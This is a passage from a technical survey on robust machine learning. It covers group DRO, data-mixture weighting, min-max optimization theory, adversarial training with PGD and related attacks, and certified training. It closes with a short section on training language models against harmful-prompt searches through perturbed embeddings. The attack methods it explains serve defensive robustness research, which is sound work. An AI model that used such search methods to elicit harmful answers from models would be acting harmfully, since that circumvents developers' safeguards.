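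In the *SAGE* (2026) comparison, neither last-layer retraining nor group DRO is better overall on the image tasks. Last-layer retraining leads by 92.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds, while group DRO leads by 88.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Last-layer retraining is the option that needs less computation when a network has learned the right features and some balanced data are available. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that models for medical images could still rely on misleading features after retraining.

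All these methods struggle when the minority group is tiny. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used image sets with only eight training examples and two validation examples in each minority group. With two validation examples, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it nearly useless for choosing settings. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent one generated altered images that would change the model's decision and added them to the training data. These images provide new evidence about the misleading feature, which reweighting the same eight examples cannot do.

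### Groups without labels

Training data often doesn't record which group each person belongs to. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) proposes a way to protect the groups anyway. It focuses on services that learn from their own users. If a speech recognizer works badly for people with a certain accent, some of them stop using it, so the next version has less data from them and works even worse for them.

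This method trains on the examples with the highest losses, using the dual of the worst-case loss over a chi-squared ball. Like conditional value at risk, it protects every group above a chosen size, regardless of who belongs to it. A group with share $\alpha$ has a chi-squared divergence of $1/\alpha-1$ from the full data, so a ball of radius 9 covers every group that makes up at least 10% of the users. Because the ball also contains collections of unrelated hard examples, the objective can be much more conservative than one based on the real groups.

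Just Train Twice, a 2021 method, estimates which examples belong to neglected groups. It first trains a model briefly, on the assumption that the model will rely on the misleading feature. It then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats each example the first model misclassified, for example 20 or 50 times. On Waterbirds, these examples should include many waterbirds on land.

In the tests by Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice had an average worst-group accuracy of 74.1% over the four tasks. Ordinary training reached 73.5%, and sampling each class equally often reached 76.2%. In practice, Just Train Twice also needs some group labels to choose its settings. In the comparison in *SAGE*, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% with group labels in the validation data and 40.6% without them.

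### Data mixtures and preferences in language models

Developers of language models have to decide how much training text to take from each source, such as web pages, books and code. DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses group DRO to set these proportions. It trains a small reference model on a default mixture, then trains a second small model with group DRO, using each source's excess loss over the reference model as the loss for that source. The source weights, averaged over the second run, become the mixture for a much larger model. In the original experiments, this mixture raised the average accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters by 6.5 points.

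The benefit was more modest in a later test on small models. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models on seven text sources. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 35.4% with uniform weights, 36.5% with DoReMi, and 37.2% with a simpler method that adjusts weights to the current loss. These differences are weak evidence because models this small do little better than guessing on several of the benchmarks. On WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%, every method scored between 49% and 51%.

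The groups can also be populations with different preferences. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model implies for the recorded choice. Group robust preference optimization minimizes the highest average loss among the groups, using updates like those of group DRO.

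Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the rest prefer B, and the model has no information about which group a person belongs to. Minimizing the average loss gives A a probability of 0.8, with a loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Minimizing the worst-group loss gives A a probability of 0.5, with a loss of 0.69 for both groups. This is fairer but helps neither group very much. Ramesh and colleagues avoid the conflict by adding a description of the group to the prompt, so the model can learn to give each group the answer it prefers. When they trained on survey data about global opinions, the worst-off groups improved and the gaps in loss between groups shrank. However, this method requires the user's group to be included in the prompt whenever the model answers.

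### A worst source that keeps changing

In the dose example, group DRO continued to prioritize group 3 after group 1 had become the worst-off. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, measured how often the worst-off data source changes when developers refine language models on several sources. Per 1,000 steps, it changed an average of 41 times in supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. The average was 31 in direct preference optimization and 20 in reinforcement learning. The counts behind these averages ranged from 0 to 124.

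Their method, DUCB-OGD, chooses one source $k$ at each step and takes an ordinary gradient step on a batch from it. It learns the current loss only for that source, so its information about the others gradually becomes outdated. It chooses the source with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_k+2C\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\log H}{N_k}},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is an average of past losses that favours recent ones, and $N_k$ is the number of past visits, discounted in the same way. $C$ is an upper limit on the loss, $H$ is the length of the memory in steps, and $\alpha$ controls how much the sampler explores. When the sampler ignores a source, $N_k$ shrinks and the second term grows, until the sampler visits the source again.

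The table shows accuracy on the worst source or test. The reinforcement-learning runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is unrelated to the method of the same abbreviation by Ramesh and colleagues.

| Training | Model | Uniform sampling | Best other adaptive method | DUCB-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 27.7% | 28.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama3.1-8B | 22.1% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
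| Preference optimization | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8% | 80.3% | 79.3% |
| Preference optimization | Llama3.2-3B | 73.8% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9% | 20.9% | 21.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, common sense | GLM4-9B | 77.9% | 82.6% | 84.9% |

DUCB-OGD came first in five of the six settings, once by only 0.05 points. AutoMixAlign, which beat it in the third row, first trains a separate specialist model for every source, while DUCB-OGD added almost no time to each step. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 and 0.7 points in the two fine-tuning settings but rose by 3.7 in the last. Some rival methods were tested in simplified versions, so the comparison with uniform sampling is more reliable.

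Zang and colleagues also bounded how much the worst source's loss exceeds the best attainable worst-source loss, summed over all training steps. For $K$ sources and $T$ steps, this total grows roughly as $K^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, so halving the average excess takes about 16 times as many steps. No method with the same limited information can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that every source's loss is convex in the parameters. This is not true of language models, for which the evidence for the method is experimental.

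### Neglect and noise

A group can have a high loss because the model fits it less well than it could, or because its outcomes are hard for any model to predict. Giving the group more weight in training can help in the first case but not in the second. The worst-group objective does not distinguish these cases because it depends only on the losses.

Suppose the patients in group 1 of the dose example differ from one another, with ideal doses that have a mean of 1 mg and a variance of 2. This adds 2 to the group's loss at every dose. The best worst-case dose falls from 2 mg to 1.5 mg, even though no common dose can remove the added loss. If the variance is 4 or more, the best worst-case dose is 1 mg. Group 1, which makes up 80% of patients, then gets its mean ideal dose, while group 3 gets 2 mg too little.

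Subtracting each group's lowest attainable loss, as minimax regret does, would restore the dose of 2 mg, but that minimum is hard to estimate. AutoMixAlign uses the specialist models for this estimate. A specialist trained on a very small group may overfit and make the group look noisier than it is. DoReMi uses its reference model, which may itself perform poorly on a source. The second model can then match the reference on that source while still performing badly.

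Chen and colleagues compare the model's performance on each subject with its own best level so far. In their experiments, group DRO with unadjusted losses eventually gave the whole training budget to code, which naturally has the largest losses. Instruction following had slipped furthest from its best level but received almost no protection. When they replayed one training run with and without their correction, the correction raised the average share of the budget given to whichever subject had slipped furthest, from 28% to 38%. This measure detects forgetting, but it would miss the neglect of a subject that the model never learned properly, because that subject has no good level to fall from.

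A more direct check is to give the group more weight temporarily and measure its loss on held-out examples. If that loss falls, the group was neglected, and more weight or more data is the right response. If only the training loss falls, the model is memorizing the group's training examples and needs new ones or stronger regularization. If neither falls, the remaining options are better labels, more informative inputs or a more capable model, because adding weight would only shift training away from groups that could still improve.

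## Solving min-max problems with neural networks

Duality can replace the adversary with a few extra variables only if the loss has a suitable structure, which neural networks generally lack. Developers therefore use one numerical search to find damaging inputs and another to adjust the weights. How well this works depends on the shape of the loss.

### What convexity and concavity provide

Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimize $f(x,y)$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. If $f$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, and both choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, there is a saddle point, a pair from which neither player gains by moving alone. It doesn't matter who moves first, and gradients show when the players have reached it. For any alternatives $x'$ and $y'$,

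$$f(x,y')-f(x',y)\le\nabla_xf(x,y)^\top(x-x')+\nabla_yf(x,y)^\top(y'-y).$$

If no small move helps either player, the right side is never positive, so no large move helps either player. Local search therefore solves the global problem. According to *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026), the number of evaluations needed grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of correct digits.

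*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a simple example of what can go wrong when the objective is not concave in the maximizer's variable. Let $f(x,y)=(x-y)^2$, which is convex in $y$, with both variables between 0 and 1. The minimizer moves $x$ toward $y$ and the maximizer moves $y$ away from $x$, so there is no saddle point. The robust choice of $x$, made before the maximizer chooses $y$, is $x=1/2$, with a worst-case loss of 1/4. But both gradients are zero whenever $x=y$, so a gradient method can stop at $x=y=0.2$ with an apparent loss of 0, although the worst-case loss there is 0.64.

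If the objective is concave in $y$, the worst case can be found for any given $x$, even when the objective is not convex in $x$. Bernasconi and colleagues note that finding a local solution then takes a polynomial number of gradient evaluations. The distance penalty of Sinha and colleagues makes the objective concave in $y$ when the penalty is large enough. Without such a penalty, the loss of a neural network is neither convex in the weights nor concave in the input.

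### Descent-ascent and cycling

Gradient descent-ascent moves $x$ down its gradient and $y$ up its own. It can fail even when the problem is convex-concave. For $f(x,y)=xy$, the saddle point is $(0,0)$, and simultaneous steps of size $\eta$ give

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\eta x_k.$$

Squaring and adding shows that the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ at every step. The pair moves at right angles to the direction of the solution, so it circles and drifts outwards. With a step size of 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps the distance is about 1.6 times its starting value. Smaller steps slow the drift but do not reverse it.

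The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original point. Substituting the trial step into the update gives

$$x_{k+1}=(1-\eta^2)x_k-\eta y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=(1-\eta^2)y_k+\eta x_k.$$

The factor $1-\eta^2$ pulls the pair inwards and more than offsets the drift when $\eta$ is below 1. The optimistic method approximates the same look-ahead without a second gradient computation by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one.

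| Method | Gradient computations per step | Distance after 100 steps of 0.1, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous descent-ascent | 1 | 1.64 |
| Alternating descent-ascent | 1 | between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.61 |

In the alternating version, the update to $y$ uses the new value of $x$. The pair then stays on an ellipse without converging, although its average approaches $(0,0)$. The guarantee for group DRO with convex losses also applies to an average of the iterates. For a neural network, however, the average of the weights over a cycle may perform worse than every set of weights in that cycle.

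The difference is much greater with larger steps. After 100 steps of size 0.5, simultaneous updates multiply the distance by about 70,000, while extragradient reduces it to 0.003% of the original. Neither extragradient nor the optimistic method has a comparable guarantee for general losses that are not convex-concave.

### Adversarial training as an algorithm

Adversarial training gives the adversary several steps for each step of the weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the adversary change every pixel of an image by up to $\varepsilon$. (Which inputs the adversary should be allowed to use is a separate question.) For a network with weights $\theta$ and loss $L$, training repeats three steps:

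1. Draw a batch of images $x$ with labels $y$, and move each image to a random point $x^0$ within its permitted range.
2. Several times, update each image to $x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_xL(\theta,x^t,y)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has left the permitted range to its edge.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on $\theta$, using the altered images and their original labels.

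The second step is known as projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in 10 classes, Mądry and colleagues allowed brightness changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 and took seven steps of 2 levels each. Each batch therefore needs eight gradient computations instead of one.

Their ordinarily trained network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 3.5% after a 20-step PGD attack. With adversarial training, the same architecture classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of attacked images correctly. Small networks that could learn to classify unaltered images sometimes gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD.

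This works only if PGD comes reasonably close to the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The endpoints were far apart, but their losses lay in a narrow range, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find inputs with a much higher loss. This is good evidence about typical searches, but it can't rule out a rare point with a much higher loss. Because an attack may miss such points, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

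Searches also often stop too early. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) examined AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks. On fewer than 100 images from each of two datasets, two of the attacks often needed more than the default number of iterations to find their best results.

Even solving the inner problem perfectly would not ensure convergence. In the earlier example $f(x,y)=xy$, with both variables between $-1$ and 1, the players cycle forever if they take turns making the best reply to each other. If $y=1$, the minimizer chooses $x=-1$, the maximizer then chooses $y=-1$, the minimizer switches to $x=1$, and the maximizer returns to $y=1$. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that best replies can fail to converge even for a linear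 classifier, in a game whose only equilibrium is robust. Adversarial training changes the weights only slightly at each step, which limits such swings but does not rule them out.

### Danskin's theorem and descent directions

The third step of adversarial training treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem is the usual justification. Write $g(\theta,\delta)=L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ for the loss under perturbation $\delta$, and $\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}g(\theta,\delta)$ for the worst-case loss. Suppose the set $S$ is compact (for images, closed and bounded), and $g$ is continuous and has a gradient in $\theta$ that varies continuously with both arguments. If $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum, then the rate of change of $\varphi$ as the weights start to move in direction $h$ is

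$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta).$$

If only one perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, $\varphi$ is differentiable and its gradient is $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$. This gradient can be computed with $\delta^*$ held fixed, because the shift in $\delta^*$ as the weights change has no first-order effect on the maximum.

Neural networks do not meet these conditions. Most contain units with kinks, such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only approximate maxima, often local ones. They argue that the gradient at a local maximum still lowers the loss against an adversary confined to a smaller region, where that maximum is the global one. This is weaker than protection over the whole permitted set. Liang and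 colleagues also warn that the weight update can be misleading when the search stops far below the maximum.

Another problem arises when several perturbations are equally bad. In a corollary, Mądry and colleagues stated that moving against the gradient at any one maximizer lowers the worst-case loss $\varphi$, as long as that gradient is nonzero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) showed that this is false. Mądry and colleagues had proved that $\varphi$ rises when the weights move along the gradient, and inferred that it falls when they move the opposite way. But $\varphi$ can have a kink and rise in both directions. Cevher's lectures, *Mathematics of Data* (2023), give the example $\max_{\delta\in[-1,1]}x\delta=|x|$. At $x=0$, the perturbation $\delta=1$ is a maximizer with gradient 1, but a step against that gradient to $x=-0.1$ raises the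 worst-case loss from 0 to 0.1.

The same thing can happen when improvement is possible. Suppose two perturbations give losses of $2+w_1+3w_2$ and $2+w_1-2w_2$, and both weights start at 0. The gradients are $(1,3)$ and $(1,-2)$. A step of 0.1 against the first gradient moves the weights to $-0.1$ and $-0.3$, which lowers the first loss to 1 but raises the second, and therefore the worst-case loss, from 2 to 2.5. A smaller step would also raise the worst-case loss, as would a step against the second gradient. However, mixing 40% of the first gradient with 60% of the second gives $(1,0)$, and a step of 0.1 against this mixture lowers both losses to 1.9.

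Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), looks for such mixtures. It finds several adversarial examples for each input and then, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes, optimizes the weights for combining their gradients. On CIFAR-10, DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training and kept it more stable. But PGD performed better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, a common way of rescaling signals between layers. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this, and Cevher concludes that the missing guarantee does not seem to matter in practice.

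One possible reason is that a step can be useful even if it raises the loss. When a worst-case loss is convex in the weights, a small enough step against the gradient at any inner maximizer brings the weights closer to the minimizer. Neural network losses are not convex in the weights, so this is only a partial explanation.

### Two kinds of overfitting

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, so it needs much less compute than PGD. It changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the gradient's sign. This finds the worst point if the loss is nearly linear over the permitted range, but training can make the loss strongly curved. Suppose the loss along the direction of the step rises to a peak at $\varepsilon/2$ and falls back to zero at $\varepsilon$. FGSM tests only the point at $\varepsilon$, so the training objective doesn't penalize the peak.

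This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. When Mądry and colleagues trained their large CIFAR-10 network against FGSM, the network had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 90.3%, so the FGSM perturbations made the images easier for it to classify. This can happen because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

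Robust overfitting can occur even when the training attack is reasonably strong. The network keeps improving on attacked training images while its accuracy on attacked test images falls. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, observed both kinds of overfitting on CIFAR-10. With 10-step PGD training, robust test accuracy peaked just after the first learning-rate reduction, at epoch 100, then declined. The table compares the best version of each network, chosen on validation data, with the last one. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and BETA is Robey and colleagues' own attack.

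| Attack used in training | Accuracy under 10-step PGD, best and last | Accuracy under APGD, best and last | Clean accuracy, best and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.6%, 1.5% | 41.6%, 0.0% | 82.0%, 75.4% |
| 10-step PGD | 46.7%, 39.9% | 44.4%, 42.6% | 83.7%, 83.2% |
| 10-step BETA | 45.7%, 45.4% | 44.3%, 44.1% | 85.4%, 85.3% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes in the second row, so a developer who tested only on unaltered images would miss the decline in accuracy under attack. The size of that decline is uncertain because it is 6.8 points under PGD but only 1.8 under APGD. The last network also did better against APGD than against PGD, which is odd because APGD is usually the stronger attack. Stopping training early prevents most of the decline, as it did for group DRO, but requires validation images and repeated attacks on them.

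### The surrogate-loss problem

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to using the same surrogate loss for both the network and the adversary. Adversarial training uses cross-entropy because the error rate gives no useful gradient. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so training the network to minimize it limits the error. But the adversary is meant to cause errors, and raising an upper bound on the error doesn't necessarily cause any.

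For example, suppose a network classifies inputs into 10 classes and there are two possible perturbations. Under the first, the network assigns 11% probability to the correct class, 9% to another class, and 10% to each of the rest. Under the second, it assigns 49% to the correct class and 51% to a wrong one. Only the second causes an error, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second. An adversary that maximizes cross-entropy therefore chooses the first and misses the successful attack.

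Robey and colleagues conclude that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" of robustness, but this is too strong if the worst-case loss is small. A wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so a true maximum below this level proves that no permitted perturbation causes an error. Mądry and colleagues relied on such a guarantee. The guarantee is useless when the maximum is large, as it must be for the roughly half of CIFAR-10 test images on which attacks still caused errors. It also requires the global maximum, which PGD cannot certify.

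Their remedy gives the adversary a different objective. Let $f_j$ be the network's score for class $j$. For each wrong class, the adversary maximizes the margin

$$M_j(\delta)=f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta),$$

and then uses the perturbation with the largest margin over all wrong classes. If this is positive, the network misclassifies the altered image. If the true maximum is negative, no permitted perturbation can cause an error. The network still minimizes cross-entropy, at the input that the adversary has found. The game is no longer zero-sum, because one player's gain is not exactly the other's loss.

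This method, best targeted attack (BETA), needs a separate search for every wrong class: nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for a task with 1,000 classes. The margin is no easier to maximize globally than cross-entropy, so the exact result does not apply to a search with 10 gradient steps.

As an attack, BETA nearly matched AutoAttack with fewer iterations. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's, which used 100 iterations and five restarts. As a training method, BETA mainly stopped the late decline in robustness. At their best, networks trained with BETA and those trained with PGD were about equally robust to APGD. The results support using the margin for attacks, but they come from one dataset and one main architecture, so they do not establish that the surrogate causes robust overfitting in general.

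### What the hardness results cover

In ordinary minimization, gradient descent needs at most about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to reach an approximate stationary point, where no small move improves the loss at a rate above $\varepsilon$. (Here $\varepsilon$ is the solution's accuracy, not the size of a perturbation.) Until it reaches such a point, each step lowers the loss by at least an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, and the loss is bounded below. Min-max problems have no comparable quantity that always falls, because progress for one player is a setback for the other. For smooth functions on suitable sets, there is always an approximate stationary pair, at which neither player has an improving direction steeper than $\varepsilon$, but this guarantee doesn't bound how long it takes to find one.

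Several of the answers involve a class of problems called PPAD, which can be described using a huge building. Each room has at most one door in and one door out, and one known room has only a door out. The path from that room must end somewhere, and the task is to find its end or any other room where a path starts or ends. Two short programs compute the next and previous room, but if room numbers have 300 binary digits, the path may pass through more rooms than atoms in the observable universe. PPAD contains every problem that can be translated efficiently into this one, including finding a Nash equilibrium. A problem is PPAD-hard if the room problem can be translated efficiently into it. No one knows a fast method for all such problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

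| Result | Problems covered | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues, 2020 | Smooth functions, joint constraints | PPAD-complete; exponentially many queries |
| Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026 | Smooth functions, separate constraints | PPAD-hard |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, May 2026 | Smooth functions, separate constraints | Exponentially many queries |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, June 2026 | Quadratic polynomials, separate constraints | PPAD-hard |

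Under joint constraints, the choices open to one player depend on the other's choice. Adversarial training has no such constraints, since the permitted changes to an image are the same whatever the weights are. The 2020 result therefore left open whether problems without joint constraints were hard. Daskalakis and colleagues also showed that deciding whether even an approximate global saddle point exists is NP-hard.

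In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) extended the hardness result to product constraints. Earlier proofs used joint constraints to keep the two players close together. Without joint constraints, if one player gains by copying the other, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead built functions for which every approximate stationary pair yields a solution to at least one of two PPAD-hard problems.

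Their result assumes that PPAD-hard problems have no fast solution. The May result needs no such assumption, but it covers only algorithms that get information about the function from its value and gradient at chosen points. Any such algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension, even with unlimited computation between queries. This applies to descent-ascent, extragradient and the optimistic method, but not to an algorithm that analyses the function's formula.

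Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that the problem remains hard even for quadratic polynomials in which no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. The function $xy$ is of this type, but it is easy because it is linear in each player's choice. The hard functions also multiply the same player's variables together, as in $x_1x_2$, which is neither convex nor concave.

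These theorems rule out a fast method that works for every function in the class, though some of them depend on the PPAD assumption. They do not show that any particular network is hard to train. Their hard functions encode a path through the building, and no one has shown that the losses of image classifiers do. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, but Bertsimas and Sim still solved a robust version with 200 items. Training also doesn't need to find a stationary pair, since a network is useful if its loss is low on attacked images it has not seen. But a general guarantee of fast convergence would have to rely on a special property of the networks or the data.

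### Robust and clean accuracy on image benchmarks

Accuracy under attack has improved greatly since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images, and 75.3% when AutoAttack can change each pixel by up to 8 levels. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a weaker attack. The best model still fails on about a quarter of the images under attack, and attacks stronger than AutoAttack could raise that share.

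The table shows averages across all the models on each benchmark. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. The last two columns show how far the models' clean accuracy falls below that of ordinary models.

| Benchmark and permitted change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Below a similar architecture | Below the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
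| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

Comparing models with similar architectures better measures how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs or more training data. About half of these comparisons use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. Using only exact matches shrinks the gap on CIFAR-100 to 14.0 points and changes the other gaps by at most 0.5 points.

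Whether robustness is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, 5.9 points above the most robust one. If the ordinary model failed on every attacked image, the robust model would be more accurate overall once attackers altered more than about 7% of the images. Below that share, the ordinary model would make fewer mistakes, but a user might still prefer the robust one if mistakes chosen by an attacker do more harm than accidental ones.

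## Choosing and relaxing the set of inputs for AI training

Training an image classifier against small pixel changes protects it only against those changes, but in use it will also receive images with fog, odd angles and objects absent from its training images. Language models face an even wider range of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Nobody can check all of them for harmful answers, or list in advance the ones that users will send. Developers therefore train against a substitute set that an algorithm can search. The conclusions they can draw depend on how that set relates to the inputs the model will receive in use.

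### When a relaxation is conservative

Let $S$ be the set of inputs that a system could meet and $T$ the substitute. A relaxation is conservative if the worst loss computed in training is never below the true worst loss over $S$. Two inequalities guarantee this:

$$\max_{x\in S}\ell(\theta,x)\ \le\ \max_{x\in T}\ell(\theta,x)\ \le\ \text{computed loss}.$$

Let $S$ be the set of inputs of interest and $T$ the set used in its place. If $T$ contains $S$, the worst loss over $S$ is at most the worst loss over $T$, so an upper bound on the loss over $T$ also holds for $S$. Gradient ascent gives only a lower bound on the worst loss over $T$. For example, if the largest loss in $T$ is 2 and the search finds only 0.5, the worst loss over $S$ could still be anything up to 2. If $T$ is only a part of $S$, every failure found in $T$ is a real failure, but finding none gives no information about the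 rest of $S$.

| Relaxation | Effect on the set of real inputs | Conservative? |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Shrinks it | No |
| Convex bounds on a network's outputs | Enlarges the set of outputs that small pixel changes can produce | Yes, for those changes only |
| Perturbed embeddings or activations | Replaces it | No, because a search gives no upper bound |
| Learned generator of hard inputs | Replaces it | No |
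| Tolerated failure probability | Shrinks it by ignoring rare inputs | No, but testing can support a statistical guarantee |
| Descriptions of situations | Enlarges it to include inputs nobody can yet produce | Only if the overseer never underestimates the chance of failure |

### Convex bounds and certified training

Certified training aims to produce classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under every permitted pixel change. The exact set of outputs these changes can produce is generally intractable to compute, so the method encloses it in a larger, simpler set.

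Suppose an input $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1, two ReLU units compute $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(-x,0)$, and the classifier is correct whenever their sum is below 1.5. The sum is $|x|$, which never exceeds 1, so the classifier is always correct. Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only the range of each unit, which is 0 to 1 for both, so it bounds the sum by 2 and can't prove this. A tighter method bounds the units from above by the lines $(1+x)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which add up to 1, so it proves that the classifier is correct.

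*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general theorem about replacing the graph of every ReLU whose input could have either sign with the smallest convex set that contains it. The resulting polytope contains every set of activations the network can produce, so a proof for the polytope also holds for the network. The certificate is therefore conservative for the permitted pixel changes, but not for changes outside that set, such as fog.

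*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) shows that tighter bounds often work worse than looser ones in training, even though they certify more images on a fixed network. The table gives the paper's results for handwritten digits when each pixel may change by up to 30% of the full brightness range. The tightness score summarizes how many images a bound certifies on one ordinarily trained network.

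| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The problem is the optimization. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network, and a perfect optimizer would do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. But training relies on gradient descent to find good weights, and tighter bounds can make that harder. When a unit's input ranges from $-1$ to 1, CROWN uses 0 as the lower bound on its output. If a tiny change in the weights extends the range to 1.01, CROWN switches to the line $y=x$, which falls to $-1$. The bound jumps although the network has hardly changed, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. DeepZ avoids such jumps, but its loss depends on the weights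 in a more complicated way than IBP's. When Jovanović and colleagues modified the bounds to improve one of these properties, they often made another worse.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes averaging the loss over random changes to the weights, which smooths out the jumps. Other leading methods deliberately shrink the IBP bounds until they are no longer valid. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes IBP as the method of choice for computing bounds in training, and notes that recent methods mix such bounds with adversarial training. An invalid bound in training does not undermine the final guarantee as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network, so the training objective can be whatever works best.

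### Perturbed embeddings and learned generators

Searching for harmful prompts token by token takes too many model evaluations to repeat at every training step. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which instead changes the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. CAT uses gradient ascent to shift the embeddings so that a harmful answer becomes more likely, then trains the model to refuse when given the shifted embeddings. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations inside the network.

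Most of the perturbed vectors match no token, so the set contains inputs that no user can type. If the perturbations must be small, the set also leaves out most real prompts. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) removed the distance limit and restricted only the number of search steps. The set then contained every prompt with the same number of tokens as the original, but the search could visit very few of them.

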